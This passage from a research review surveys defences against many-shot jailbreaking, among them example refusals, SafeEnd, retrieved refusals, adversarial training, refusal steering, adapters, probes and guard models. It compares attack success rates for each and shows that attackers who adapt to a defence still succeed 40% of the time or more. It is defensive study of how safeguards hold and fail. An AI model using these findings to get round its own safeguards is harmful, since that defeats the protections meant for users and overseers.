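where each $x_i$ is a harmful request, each $y_i$ is a refusal and $x$ is the user's message. The same pairs serve every user, and they needn't be about the same subject as the message.

One or two safe examples worked much better against some attacks than others. Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, gave harmful answers to 60% of requests when the attacker added a string of text found by automated search on other models. Putting two example refusals in the prompt cut that to 4%. When the attacker instead used a second model to keep rewording the request, two example refusals cut Vicuna's rate only from 59% to 48%, though they cut GPT-4's from 20% to 2%.

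Wei and colleagues offer a reason why a defender might need fewer examples than an attacker. They use the same two modes as the belief account, with prior probability $\lambda$ for the harmful one, and assume that each example favours its own mode by at least $\Delta$ in log-odds. To bring the model's behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the pure harmful mode or the pure safe mode, it is enough to have

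$$k_{\text{harmful}} \geq \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right), \qquad k_{\text{safe}} \geq \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

With the invented values $\lambda = 0.001$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 1$, the attacker needs 13 examples and the defender needs 6. The defender needs fewer because safety training has already made the safe mode likely. But each formula assumes that the prompt contains only one kind of example, and in a many-shot attack it contains both.

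Wei and colleagues also tested that case on Vicuna-7B. The table shows the attack success rate in percent when the developer's refusals come before the attacker's harmful examples.

| Harmful examples | No refusals | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 45 | 38 | 36 |
| 10 | 87 | 59 | 56 |

Example refusals helped in every row, but after ten harmful examples, more than half of the requests still got a harmful answer. A second refusal added little to the first. If the model has a long context window, an attacker can keep adding harmful examples. In tests by Anil and colleagues with 205 harmful examples, in-context defence lowered the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. A written warning added to the prompt cut it to 2%.

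The gap between 54% and 2% is hard to explain if refusals and warnings both work only by offsetting the harmful examples. A couple of refusals can offset very little when there are 205 harmful examples. A warning can change what all 205 are evidence of, much as a system message that marked bad advice as untrusted stopped Gemini from copying it. But the comparison covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the warning also made the model refuse harmless ones.

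It is also unclear whether in-context defence makes models refuse safe requests. Wei and colleagues describe the defence as harmless because adding two example refusals to the prompt barely changed the scores of Vicuna and GPT-4 on two sets of general tasks, but neither set was designed to measure over-refusal.

### One refusal at the end

Chen and colleagues, who measured how harmful examples shift a model's activations, put the refusal at the end of the prompt instead of the start. Their defence, SafeEnd, follows the user's request with one fixed pair, a question about getting round a system's security checks and a two-sentence refusal. They theorise that harmful examples act like fine-tuning, and describe the added pair as a small amount of training in the opposite direction.

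The table compares this defence with others that don't change the model's weights. It gives attack success rates, in percent, on HarmBench requests with 32 harmful examples in the prompt.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 39.5 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| In-context defence, ten refusals | 55.0 | 34.0 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to put safety first | 52.0 | 31.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
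| SafeEnd, one refusal | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Two defences that retrain the model left Llama's rate at 25% and 28%, so on these figures SafeEnd's one short example did better than hours of fine-tuning. With SafeEnd, Llama's rate also never went above about 4% as the number of harmful examples grew from 32 to 256.

To test whether position was responsible, Chen and colleagues put the same pair in three places in Llama's prompt. The attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the pair at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful examples, and 4.2% with it at the end. The 58.0% figure agrees well with the other results for refusals at the front. One refusal lowered the success rate by 5.5 points, ten lowered it by 8.5, and in-context defence lowered it by 7 in the test on Claude 2.0 with 205 harmful examples.

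The test doesn't include a safe example between the last harmful example and the user's request, where an ordinary demonstration would go. Wei and colleagues had already suggested placing safe examples after an existing conversation. Without results for that position, it's unclear whether SafeEnd works because the refusal is recent or because it comes after the request.

SafeEnd cost little on harmless tasks. Llama's average over seven benchmarks of reasoning, conversation and long documents slipped from 33.9 to 33.6. Over-refusal hardly moved either:

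| | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | Qwen2.5-7B, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.0% | 8.0% | 19.3% | 1.6% |
| SafeEnd | 9.2% | 8.4% | 19.7% | 3.2% |

XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and OKTest contains everyday questions. Qwen's rate on OKTest doubled, but it was very low to begin with.

Chen and colleagues' main table and text disagree on some of the undefended rates. The table gives 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen with 32 harmful examples. In the text, Llama reaches 63.5% with 64 examples, and Qwen rises from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% by 256. If the text is right, SafeEnd cut Qwen's rate at 32 examples by about 18 points instead of 36. That would still be a large effect, and the rates with SafeEnd are low in both the table and the text.

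### What is the model answering?

A prompt normally ends with the question the model should answer, but SafeEnd adds an example question and a refusal after the user's request. Chen and colleagues don't say how the model returns to that request, and there are at least three possible explanations.

The software might start a new assistant turn straight after the pair's refusal. The model would then have no unanswered request and might simply refuse again. Or the software might insert the pair into the user's message, so that the model responds to the request and the sample refusal together. The pair would then be something like a written reminder. Or the software might repeat the request after the pair, which would turn SafeEnd into ordinary in-context defence with the refusal close to the request.

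The safety results fit the first possibility well. Chen and colleagues also tested two attacks that work through a conversation, on four models and two sets of requests. These attacks succeeded between 36% and 100% of the time without a defence, and SafeEnd reduced all 16 success rates to zero. For the many-shot attack and a variant of it, SafeEnd reduced success rates from between 10% and 96% to between 3.5% and 4.9%. The defended rates hardly depend on the model, the attack or the requests, as one would expect if the models had stopped responding to the requests altogether. Llama Guard 3, the classifier used to judge whether replies were safe, would classify a refusal of the sample question as safe.

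The utility results suggest otherwise. Llama solved 77.8% of a set of school maths problems with SafeEnd and 78.1% without it. A model that merely continued from the refusal would have solved almost none. So if Chen and colleagues arranged the prompt the same way for both kinds of test, the model must have returned to the user's question, which makes the second or third possibility more likely.

Reading the replies would settle much of this, since a refusal that mentions the user's subject is clearly a response to the user. Another useful control would be to end the prompt with a harmless question and its answer. If that also stopped the attack, the effect would come from the interruption rather than the refusal.

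The order of the text is a separate problem for the fine-tuning explanation. According to this explanation, the pair moves the request's activations back to where they were before the attack. But models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A refusal placed after the request can't change the request's activations, only what the model computes next.

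### Examples under two kinds of system prompt

Safe examples usually appear alongside written instructions, and the two may interact. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, compared two kinds of system prompt. The role prompt described the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant that refuses harmful requests, while the task prompt instructed it to give helpful, accurate and safe answers and refuse anything harmful. The researchers paired each prompt with either three general examples, such as a question about the capital of France, or three refusals.

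Examples reportedly strengthen role prompts by up to 4.5 percentage points and weaken task prompts by up to 21.2. Both extremes come from Qwen-7B-Chat, tested against a set of six known jailbreaks. Adding refusal examples to the role prompt raised the model's share of safe answers from 94.6% to 99.1%, while adding general examples to the task prompt lowered it from 96.5% to 75.3%.

The averages are less clear-cut than the headline finding. Wang and colleagues tested the combinations on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, including Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on. The table below shows changes in the share of safe answers, in percentage points. The first column gives the averages they reported for AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The next two give those averages recalculated from their results for each model, and the last gives the averages they reported across all four datasets.

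| Added to the prompt | Reported | All five models | Without the reasoning model | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt, general examples | +2.0 | +0.1 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Role prompt, refusals | +2.2 | −0.9 | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| Task prompt, general examples | −6.6 | −6.6 | −7.0 | −3.0 |
| Task prompt, refusals | −8.7 | −8.7 | −6.9 | −4.0 |

The reported figures for role prompts exclude the reasoning model, which did badly, while those for task prompts include it. Getting the +2.0 also requires excluding Llama-2, whose safe answers fell slightly. With all five models included, role prompts gained nothing on average. Across all the datasets, every average change is negative, and the spread between individual results is larger than the averages.

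Examples did more harm alongside the task prompt than alongside the role prompt, whether or not the reasoning model is included. This result supports Wang and colleagues' advice not to combine examples with task prompts much better than it supports their advice to add examples to role prompts.

There was also little left for the examples to improve, because the system prompts had already raised the average share of safe answers on AdvBench from 75% to 95% with the role prompt and 91% with the task prompt. As with the warning text on Claude 2.0, plain instructions produced most of the improvement.

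Wang and colleagues explain the difference between the prompts in two ways. Examples of good behaviour, they argue, confirm the identity that a role prompt sets up. With a task prompt, the examples compete with the instruction for the model's attention. If the instruction has length $L_0$ and the examples $L_F$, the instruction's share of attention should shrink roughly as

$$\frac{L_0}{L_0 + L_F}$$

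Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because it should also affect a role prompt, which sits in the same place and is about as long. They also take the larger loss from refusal examples as a sign that longer examples dilute more. But without the reasoning model, the two kinds of example did almost equal damage, at 7.0 and 6.9 points. The difference could also come from the particular wording, since they used only one for each kind of prompt. They describe their explanations as hypotheses that still need to be checked by examining the models' attention directly.

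Three example refusals cut the reasoning model's share of safe answers from 90.8% to 77.6% with the role prompt and from 77.4% to 61.5% with the task prompt. One small model isn't enough to show that reasoning caused the drop, but developers can't assume that example refusals make such models safer. The result deserves a follow-up because most leading models now reason before they answer.

### Choosing examples to match the request

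In-context defence adds the same refusals to every prompt, whereas safety context retrieval selects refusals of requests that resemble the user's message. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, started with a store of 50,000 harmful requests and their refusals. A separate model converts each request into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar lists. When a user sends a message, the system converts it the same way, finds the four closest requests in the store and adds them to the prompt with their refusals.

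When somebody reports a new kind of jailbreak, the developer can add examples of it with suitable refusals to the store, and every model that uses the store benefits without retraining. For two of the three new attacks in the study, adding 8 to 16 examples was enough for the system to retrieve the right kind of example almost every time, even from the full store.

Against 50 harmful examples, retrieval cut the average attack success rate on three open models from 45.4% to 7.4%. Fixed refusals cut it to 20.3% and a written reminder to be safe cut it to 21.3%. Qwen2.5-7B benefited least, going from 32.8% to 14.0%. The improvement on newly reported attacks was more uneven:

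| New attack | No defence | Fixed refusals | Retrieved refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |

Before this test, the researchers added 100 examples of each attack to the store. The last column therefore shows how well the store protects a model against attacks that somebody has already reported, but not against new ones.

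The effect can't be attributed to the examples alone, either. The system puts them between two instructions, one at the top to help only in a safe and ethical manner and one just before the user's message to answer in that way. Because written warnings worked well elsewhere, the natural control is the same instructions without examples, but the study doesn't include it. The separate reminder, at 21.3%, suggests that the retrieved examples add something, but its wording and position may differ from those of the instructions here.

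Scores on harmless tasks changed little on average. Llama-3.1's score on school maths problems fell from 82.3% to 80.2%, which the researchers mistakenly call an improvement, and the three models' average on that test fell from 70.3% to 69.1%. On a programming test, Llama lost 4.3 points and Qwen gained 11.6, so individual scores vary too much to support firm conclusions.

None of these tests measures over-refusal, which is a particular risk with retrieval. For every message, including harmless ones, the system searches a store that contains only requests a model should refuse. If someone asks how to kill a computer process, the system could place four refusals about killing people before the question. Maths problems and programming exercises would seldom expose this problem because they don't resemble the stored requests.

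Retrieval also increased total running time on one benchmark from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds, and the second model nearly doubled the memory needed.

### Adding examples only to risky prompts

Safe examples take up room in every prompt, even though most users aren't attacking the model. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on performance by adding eight safe examples to ordinary prompts for models that accept images and text. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's average score on standard benchmarks fell from 79.1 to 76.8, and its score on visual maths problems fell from 79.0 to 75.6. The average for the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, fell from 59.2 to 56.1. These losses are several times larger than SafeEnd's, though SafeEnd adds only one short example and Chen and colleagues tested it on text.

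Their remedy is to add examples only when a prompt looks risky. A small classifier reads the message and the examples that came with it and gives a score $u$ between 0 and 1. Two thresholds, which the researchers set by training, divide the prompts into three groups:

| Score | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | The model answers as usual |
| Between the thresholds | The system adds safe examples just before the user's request |
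| Above the upper threshold | The system refuses outright |

This is called risk-gated injection. The safe examples are meant as counter-evidence in the researchers' belief account, and go into the position that the SafeEnd test left out. On Qwen3-VL-8B with text attacks, the full system cut the attack success rate from 53.1% to 24.4%, while adding safe examples to every prompt cut it only to 36.5%. The benchmark average was 71.5 with the gate, 70.3 with examples in every prompt and 72.1 with no defence.

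The system adds examples less often but stops more attacks, partly because it refused 21.5% of the harmful text prompts outright. Removing these refusals raised the attack success rate to 30.1%. Removing the safe examples but keeping the refusals raised it to 45.1%, so the examples contribute more to the defence.

Gating can't explain why the 30.1% is still better than the 36.5% from adding examples to every prompt. A system that adds examples to only some harmful prompts shouldn't stop more attacks than one that adds the same examples to all of them. The two systems probably used different examples, in which case part of the advantage comes from better examples.

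The classifier's training data also leaves the risk of over-refusal unresolved. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 520 harmful prompts and 520 everyday questions about pictures, two sets that are easy to tell apart. In a balanced test with a single cut-off at 0.5, it missed 3.3% of harmful prompts and flagged 2.4% of harmless ones. Harmless questions on sensitive subjects are harder to classify, and the system can refuse them before they reach the main model.

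### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows what the developer has added can look for prompts that still work. Two of these defences have been tested against such attackers.

Wei and colleagues ran two automated searches against Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen with the refusals in place, so the searches could adjust to them. Two refusals lowered the average success rate of one search from 65% to 40%, and of the other from 67% to 44%. The defence had been much more effective against strings that attackers prepared without knowing about the refusals, lowering the average for the same three models from 39% to 8%. Both searches changed the wording of single requests, and nobody has published a comparable search that works on hundreds of examples.

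Zhang and colleagues let the attacker try to lower the classifier's risk score while keeping the attack effective. On Qwen3-VL-8B, image attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time without a defence. Risk-gated injection cut this to 25.6% against an attacker who ignored the classifier, but only to 46.8% against one who targeted it, a loss of about two-thirds of the protection. Hardening the classifier against such attacks lowered the rate to 40.8%.

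SafeEnd has no reported results against stronger, adaptive attackers, which Chen and colleagues suggest testing in future work. It relies on one fixed example, which is published in the paper. Safety context retrieval was tested against two attacks in which a model repeatedly revises its request. These still succeeded 15.9% and 10.1% of the time on average, but neither targeted the retrieval step. Wang and colleagues used six ready-made jailbreaks. The 2% figure for written warnings comes from the ordinary many-shot attack.

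Success rates under these defences were therefore below 10% only when attackers did not take the defences into account. When attackers did, every rate cited above was at least 40%.

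## Defences by training, input cleaning and internal steering

Safe examples and written warnings do not change a model's weights. Anil and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness through further training, and judged each attempt by how it changed the power law.

### Training that delays the attack

During ordinary chat training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, harmful answers became less likely overall, but each added example still made them more likely at about the same rate. In the relationship between the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers and the number of examples, the intercept rose and the slope did not fall.

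They then trained on the attack itself, fine-tuning a model on many-shot prompts that had up to ten unsafe examples and a harmless final answer. In the reinforcement learning version, which used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, similar prompts replaced the usual harmlessness training, and a second model scored the answers and penalised harmful ones. The intercept rose again, but neither version changed the slope much, even in tests with up to 30 examples, or moved the floor $K$ significantly.

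On a log-log plot, this kind of training raises the line without changing its slope. If the floor is zero, an attacker then needs a fixed multiple of the original number of examples to reach the same NLL. That multiple can be large when the slope is shallow, but it doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. A model that was safe at every prompt length its context window allowed can therefore become unsafe when the developer enlarges the window.

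The fine-tuning taught the model to give harmless answers. When the examples in the prompt showed harmless answers, the slope for those answers fell to about zero, because the model already gave them without the examples. Unsafe examples could still shift the model away from harmless answers.

### A flatter slope in a small model

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result when they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 texts. Some were many-shot prompts with 8 to 65 examples of an assistant answering harmful questions or insulting the user, followed by a proper final answer. The training loss covered only that final answer, so the model was trained to break the pattern rather than continue it. The other texts were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, meant to preserve the model's conversational ability and in-context learning.

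The defence combined the training with input cleaning. A company that hosts a model can delete role markers from the text a user submits, so that a pasted dialogue no longer looks like the model's own earlier replies. Half of the many-shot training prompts kept the genuine markers, and the other half replaced them with varying made-up ones.

The table shows the average percentage of answers that two AI judges rated inappropriate. Each test used 100 prompts with 48 unsafe examples, except in the third set, where only 28 fit. The first set and the insults came from the same sources as the training data, while the second and third sets were new.

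| Test set | No defence | Cleaning only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful requests 2 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful requests 3 | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Cleaning alone stopped almost all the harmful answers but only about a third of the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that cleaning worked partly because the model was weak and may not have recognised a dialogue without the familiar markers. If so, larger models might benefit less. On Claude 2.0, changing the role markers affected the intercept but not the slope.

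The success rates are too close to zero to distinguish between the defences, so the slopes are more useful. In the results below, a negative slope means that inappropriate answers became more likely as the number of examples increased.

| Defence | Harmful 1 | Harmful 2 | Harmful 3 | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning only | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Training only | −0.011 | +0.010 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
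| Both | −0.013 | +0.003 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

(These slopes use the logarithm of the NLL per token, so they aren't directly comparable with the exponents for Claude 2.0.)

Training eliminated the downward slope on three sets and roughly halved it on the first. From that remaining slope, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers would begin to appear at about 256 examples. That prompt would be about 32,000 tokens long, four times the context window they used but well within the windows of many current models, so on this set their training also only delays the effect. The paper doesn't explain why the slope remained on a set the model had trained on but disappeared on two it hadn't.

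### What the training cost

After training, the model refused fewer of the harmless requests in OR-Bench and slightly more of the harmful ones, though the increase could be chance. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which could also be chance.

A parity task tested whether the training had damaged in-context learning. The prompt shows strings of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of "evens" and "odds", and the model has to work out the rule without instructions. With 1 to 64 examples, the trained and untrained models did equally well. This is encouraging, but the test favours the trained model, because its training data included number puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning. A harder test would check whether a user could still teach the model an unusual but harmless way of answering. That is closer to what an attacker's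 examples do, so the training is more likely to have damaged it.

The one visible drawback of the training was that both judges preferred the untrained model's replies in long, ordinary conversations. In side-by-side comparisons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the untrained model's reply 53% of the time and the trained model's 22%, while GPT-4 preferred them 53% and 18%. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that a larger and more varied set of normal conversations would fix this.

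They also tried training the model on both the unsafe replies inside the examples and the final answer. This flattened the slopes very well, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour.

### Why one slope flattened and the other did not

The two studies differ most obviously in prompt length. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful examples or 65 insults and tested on no more than 48, so they never tested their model on an attack longer than those in its training data.

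That can't be the whole explanation, because the curves for Claude 2.0 would then have been flat up to ten examples and fallen only after that. Anil and colleagues report a slope that hardly changed.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the cleaned dialogues in their training data, and say that without these the model did not generalise beyond its training set. Model size may matter too. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama could be easier to protect than a larger model.

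The flat lines are also ambiguous. They could reflect a lower exponent or a higher floor, which a straight-line fit can't easily distinguish over a range of 48 examples. Either would be a real improvement. But the decline could also resume beyond the tested range, as Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge. Neither paper includes the experiment that would settle most of this, which is to train one model on up to ten examples and another on up to 50, then test both with several hundred.

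### From short attacks to long ones

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks made against it. Long training prompts are expensive, so developers would like short ones to be enough. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies this for a different attack, which adds a string of tokens found by automated search after the harmful request.

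Their theory, though, is about examples in a prompt. A simplified one-layer transformer learns a linear regression from $N$ clean examples, followed by $M$ examples whose inputs an attacker has shifted by a limited amount. If the model trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ shifted examples and then faces $M_{\text{test}}$ of them, its error is at most

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

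where $d$ is the number of features in each input. Only the last term depends on the length of the attack. It can be rewritten using

$$\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4} = \left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4$$

so it stays the same as long as $M_{\text{train}}$ grows with the square root of $M_{\text{test}}$. An attack four times as long requires training attacks only twice as long. (The result is an upper limit on the error, and it assumes that the attack isn't much longer than the clean part of the prompt.)

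Fu and colleagues then trained five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on strings of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with strings of up to 120 tokens. When the same search method produced the training and test strings, the attack success rate rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M$ is the string length in tokens, with correlations above 0.7 in every model. With other search methods, the correlation was often weak or absent, sometimes because training had brought the success rate close to zero. Training on 20 tokens reduced success rates by at least 30% in every setting and took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50 tokens.

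Training on 20 tokens and testing on 120 gives a ratio of 0.55, the same as training on 10 demonstrations and testing on 30. If the square-root rule applied to demonstrations, Claude 2.0's training should have helped at 30 demonstrations, and in one sense it did, because the intercept rose. Fu and colleagues measured success rates, which can fall when only the intercept changes, so their results don't show that short training flattens the slope.

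The theory also fits many-shot jailbreaking only loosely, because it assumes an attacker who distorts the inputs of examples that otherwise follow the right rule. In many-shot jailbreaking, the unsafe demonstrations follow a clear rule that the developer doesn't want the model to learn. *LongSafety* (2025) gives another reason for caution, since safety instructions made all four models it tested safer on long prompts but left a significant safety gap between long and short prompts. It recommends methods designed for long text, such as safety training on long data.

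### Steering a model towards refusal

A developer who controls the software that runs a model can also change its activations directly. In refusal steering, researchers average the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and take the difference as a direction $u$. Adding a multiple of it to an activation $h$,

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

pushes the model towards refusing. Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the push.

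Steering a model towards refusal on every prompt would make it refuse harmless requests too. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, therefore steer only when a small detector classifies a prompt as harmful. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers, this cut the success rate of one jailbreak from 98% to 5%. But they point out that returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector flagged a prompt worked just as well, so the steering itself added no protection.

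More usefully, they found that different kinds of model represent harm in a similar way. They could transfer a direction from Llama to Falcon-Mamba by rotating it. With few labelled prompts for Falcon-Mamba, the transferred direction flagged 11.4 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than a detector trained on those labels, at the same 5% false-alarm rate. A developer could therefore reuse part of a detector when moving to a new model design.

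Bosco and Srinivasan didn't test many-shot prompts, but Ackerman and Panickssery found that steering failed against them. They tried to strengthen Llama's internal distinction between the user's text and its own, using several directions, layers and strengths. Each version was either too weak to stop the jailbreaks or so strong that it also disrupted normal processing of the prompt. This fits the worry that harmful and harmless examples work through the same mechanism, at least for this kind of intervention.

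### Constitutional adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja, whose defences held up when they padded prompts with harmless text, use training to find a better direction. They start from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. Claude Opus 5 used it to write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations in which an AI acts on its principles under pressure. It also wrote a control set of about the same size, based on a handbook about working carefully that has no ethical content.

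They then train one adapter on each set. An adapter is a pair of small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product modifies one of the model's weight matrices, $W$. The defence is the difference between the two adapters:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K)$$

$C$ stands for the constitution and $K$ for the control. The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common, such as their format and tone, and leaves more of the ethical content. For a model with 4 billion weights, the combined adapter has 426,000, about 0.01% as many. None of the training texts contains a harmful request or a jailbreak.

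The table gives approximate attack success rates in percent for Qwen3.5-4B, calculated from the improvements that Lowet and Kurzeja report. In the conversational attacks, another model adapts its approach over several turns. The adapter's figures are averages over three training runs.

| Defence | Four fixed jailbreaks | Two conversational attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 97 |
| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 13 | 93 |
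| Refusal steering | 11 | 90 |
| Constitutional adapter | 4 | 67 |

The adapter was clearly the best of these against conversational attacks, but two-thirds of those attacks still succeeded. Results also varied between runs, with the improvement against one of these attacks ranging from 16 to 34 points depending on the random seed. In three other model families, the effects were generally similar but somewhat smaller and less consistent.

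At the default strength, over-refusal rose by 10 to 18 points, about as much as with refusal steering. General knowledge and maths hardly changed, while coding and tool use got worse. A company can reduce these side effects by lowering $\alpha$ for ordinary users and raising it when a session looks suspicious, which it can't do with a model whose weights it has permanently retrained.

No one has tested constitutional adapters on many-shot attacks. The closest evidence comes from conversational attacks, but these run for only a dozen or so turns, while many-shot prompts can contain hundreds of unsafe examples.

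### Classifiers in deployed products

Separate classifiers can block a prompt or an answer without changing how the main model learns. Anthropic had already introduced some mitigations when Anil and colleagues published their findings in 2024. Hackster's *LLM Guardrails Fall to a Simple "Many-Shot Jailbreaking" Attack, Anthropic Warns* lists them as fine-tuning, and classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model. It credits the prompt measures with reducing the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. These figures match those for the written warning in the research paper, so they probably describe that experiment and not how the finished product performs.

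More recent statements concern misuse in general. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. Some blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes company figures showing that more than 95% of sessions involve no such switch, but it also describes the filters as quite sensitive. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining sessions were harmless.

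Running a second large model on every prompt takes a lot of compute. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations the main model has already computed, takes less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested one on Claude Sonnet 4, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real user conversations. The probe was nearly as robust as separate classifiers, and combining the two improved robustness and reduced compute.

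Google has also put probes into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind them, which deals with requests for help with cyberattacks. Long prompts were a major difficulty. A simple probe gives every token a score $s_j$ and averages the scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage in a long text almost disappears. Their solution takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. Leaving out the weights that the probe gives to individual tokens, the two scores are

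$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_t \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}s_j$$

If ten tokens in a row score 5 and the other 9,990 score 0, the first formula gives 0.005 and the second gives 5.

The simple averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, and a more flexible probe that weights tokens by importance missed 88%. Training the flexible probe on long prompts cut its misses to 1.3% but required 22 times the training resources. The ten-token version missed 3.0% without training on long prompts, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

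It did much worse on requests that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose, missing 42%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. Their long prompts also pose a different problem from prompts full of unsafe examples, because each contains a single harmful request among large amounts of code.

### Guards on many-shot prompts

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested many-shot prompts on freely available guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They first hid harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia passages. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of harmful texts that 15 guards caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. When they filled the same length with copies of the harmful text, the share fell only from 85% to 68%, so the harmless text reduced detection more than length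 did.

The average detection rate of six guards fell from 93% on the shortest many-shot prompts to 39% on prompts 16 times as long, even though such prompts consist almost entirely of harmful text. Over all lengths, Qwen3Guard caught every prompt and PolyGuard caught 99.7%, while YuFeng-XGuard caught 10.6%. YuFeng-XGuard gave no valid verdict in 88% of cases, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the demonstrations. A guard that is itself a language model also learns from the examples it reads, and they can distract it from its task.

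One defence splits the prompt into pieces of at most 512 words, checks each piece separately and blocks the whole prompt if any piece looks unsafe. All six guards then caught every many-shot prompt, presumably because each piece holds too few examples to influence the guard. A second method, which needs less computation and increases the guard's attention to harmful passages, raised the average detection rate on many-shot prompts only from 74% to 80%.

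Checking in pieces takes more computation, and it gives the guard more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless pieces, and the errors are independent, the chance of blocking a harmless text with $N$ pieces is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If each harmless piece had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged (an invented rate), a harmless text of 64 pieces, or about 32,000 words, would have a 6.2% chance of at least one false alarm. The many-shot test contained no harmless prompts, so the perfect score on it does not measure this risk. On the three test sets that mixed safe and unsafe texts, the average balance between catches and false alarms improved. Even so, a service that accepts whole books needs a far lower error rate per piece than one that accepts only short messages.
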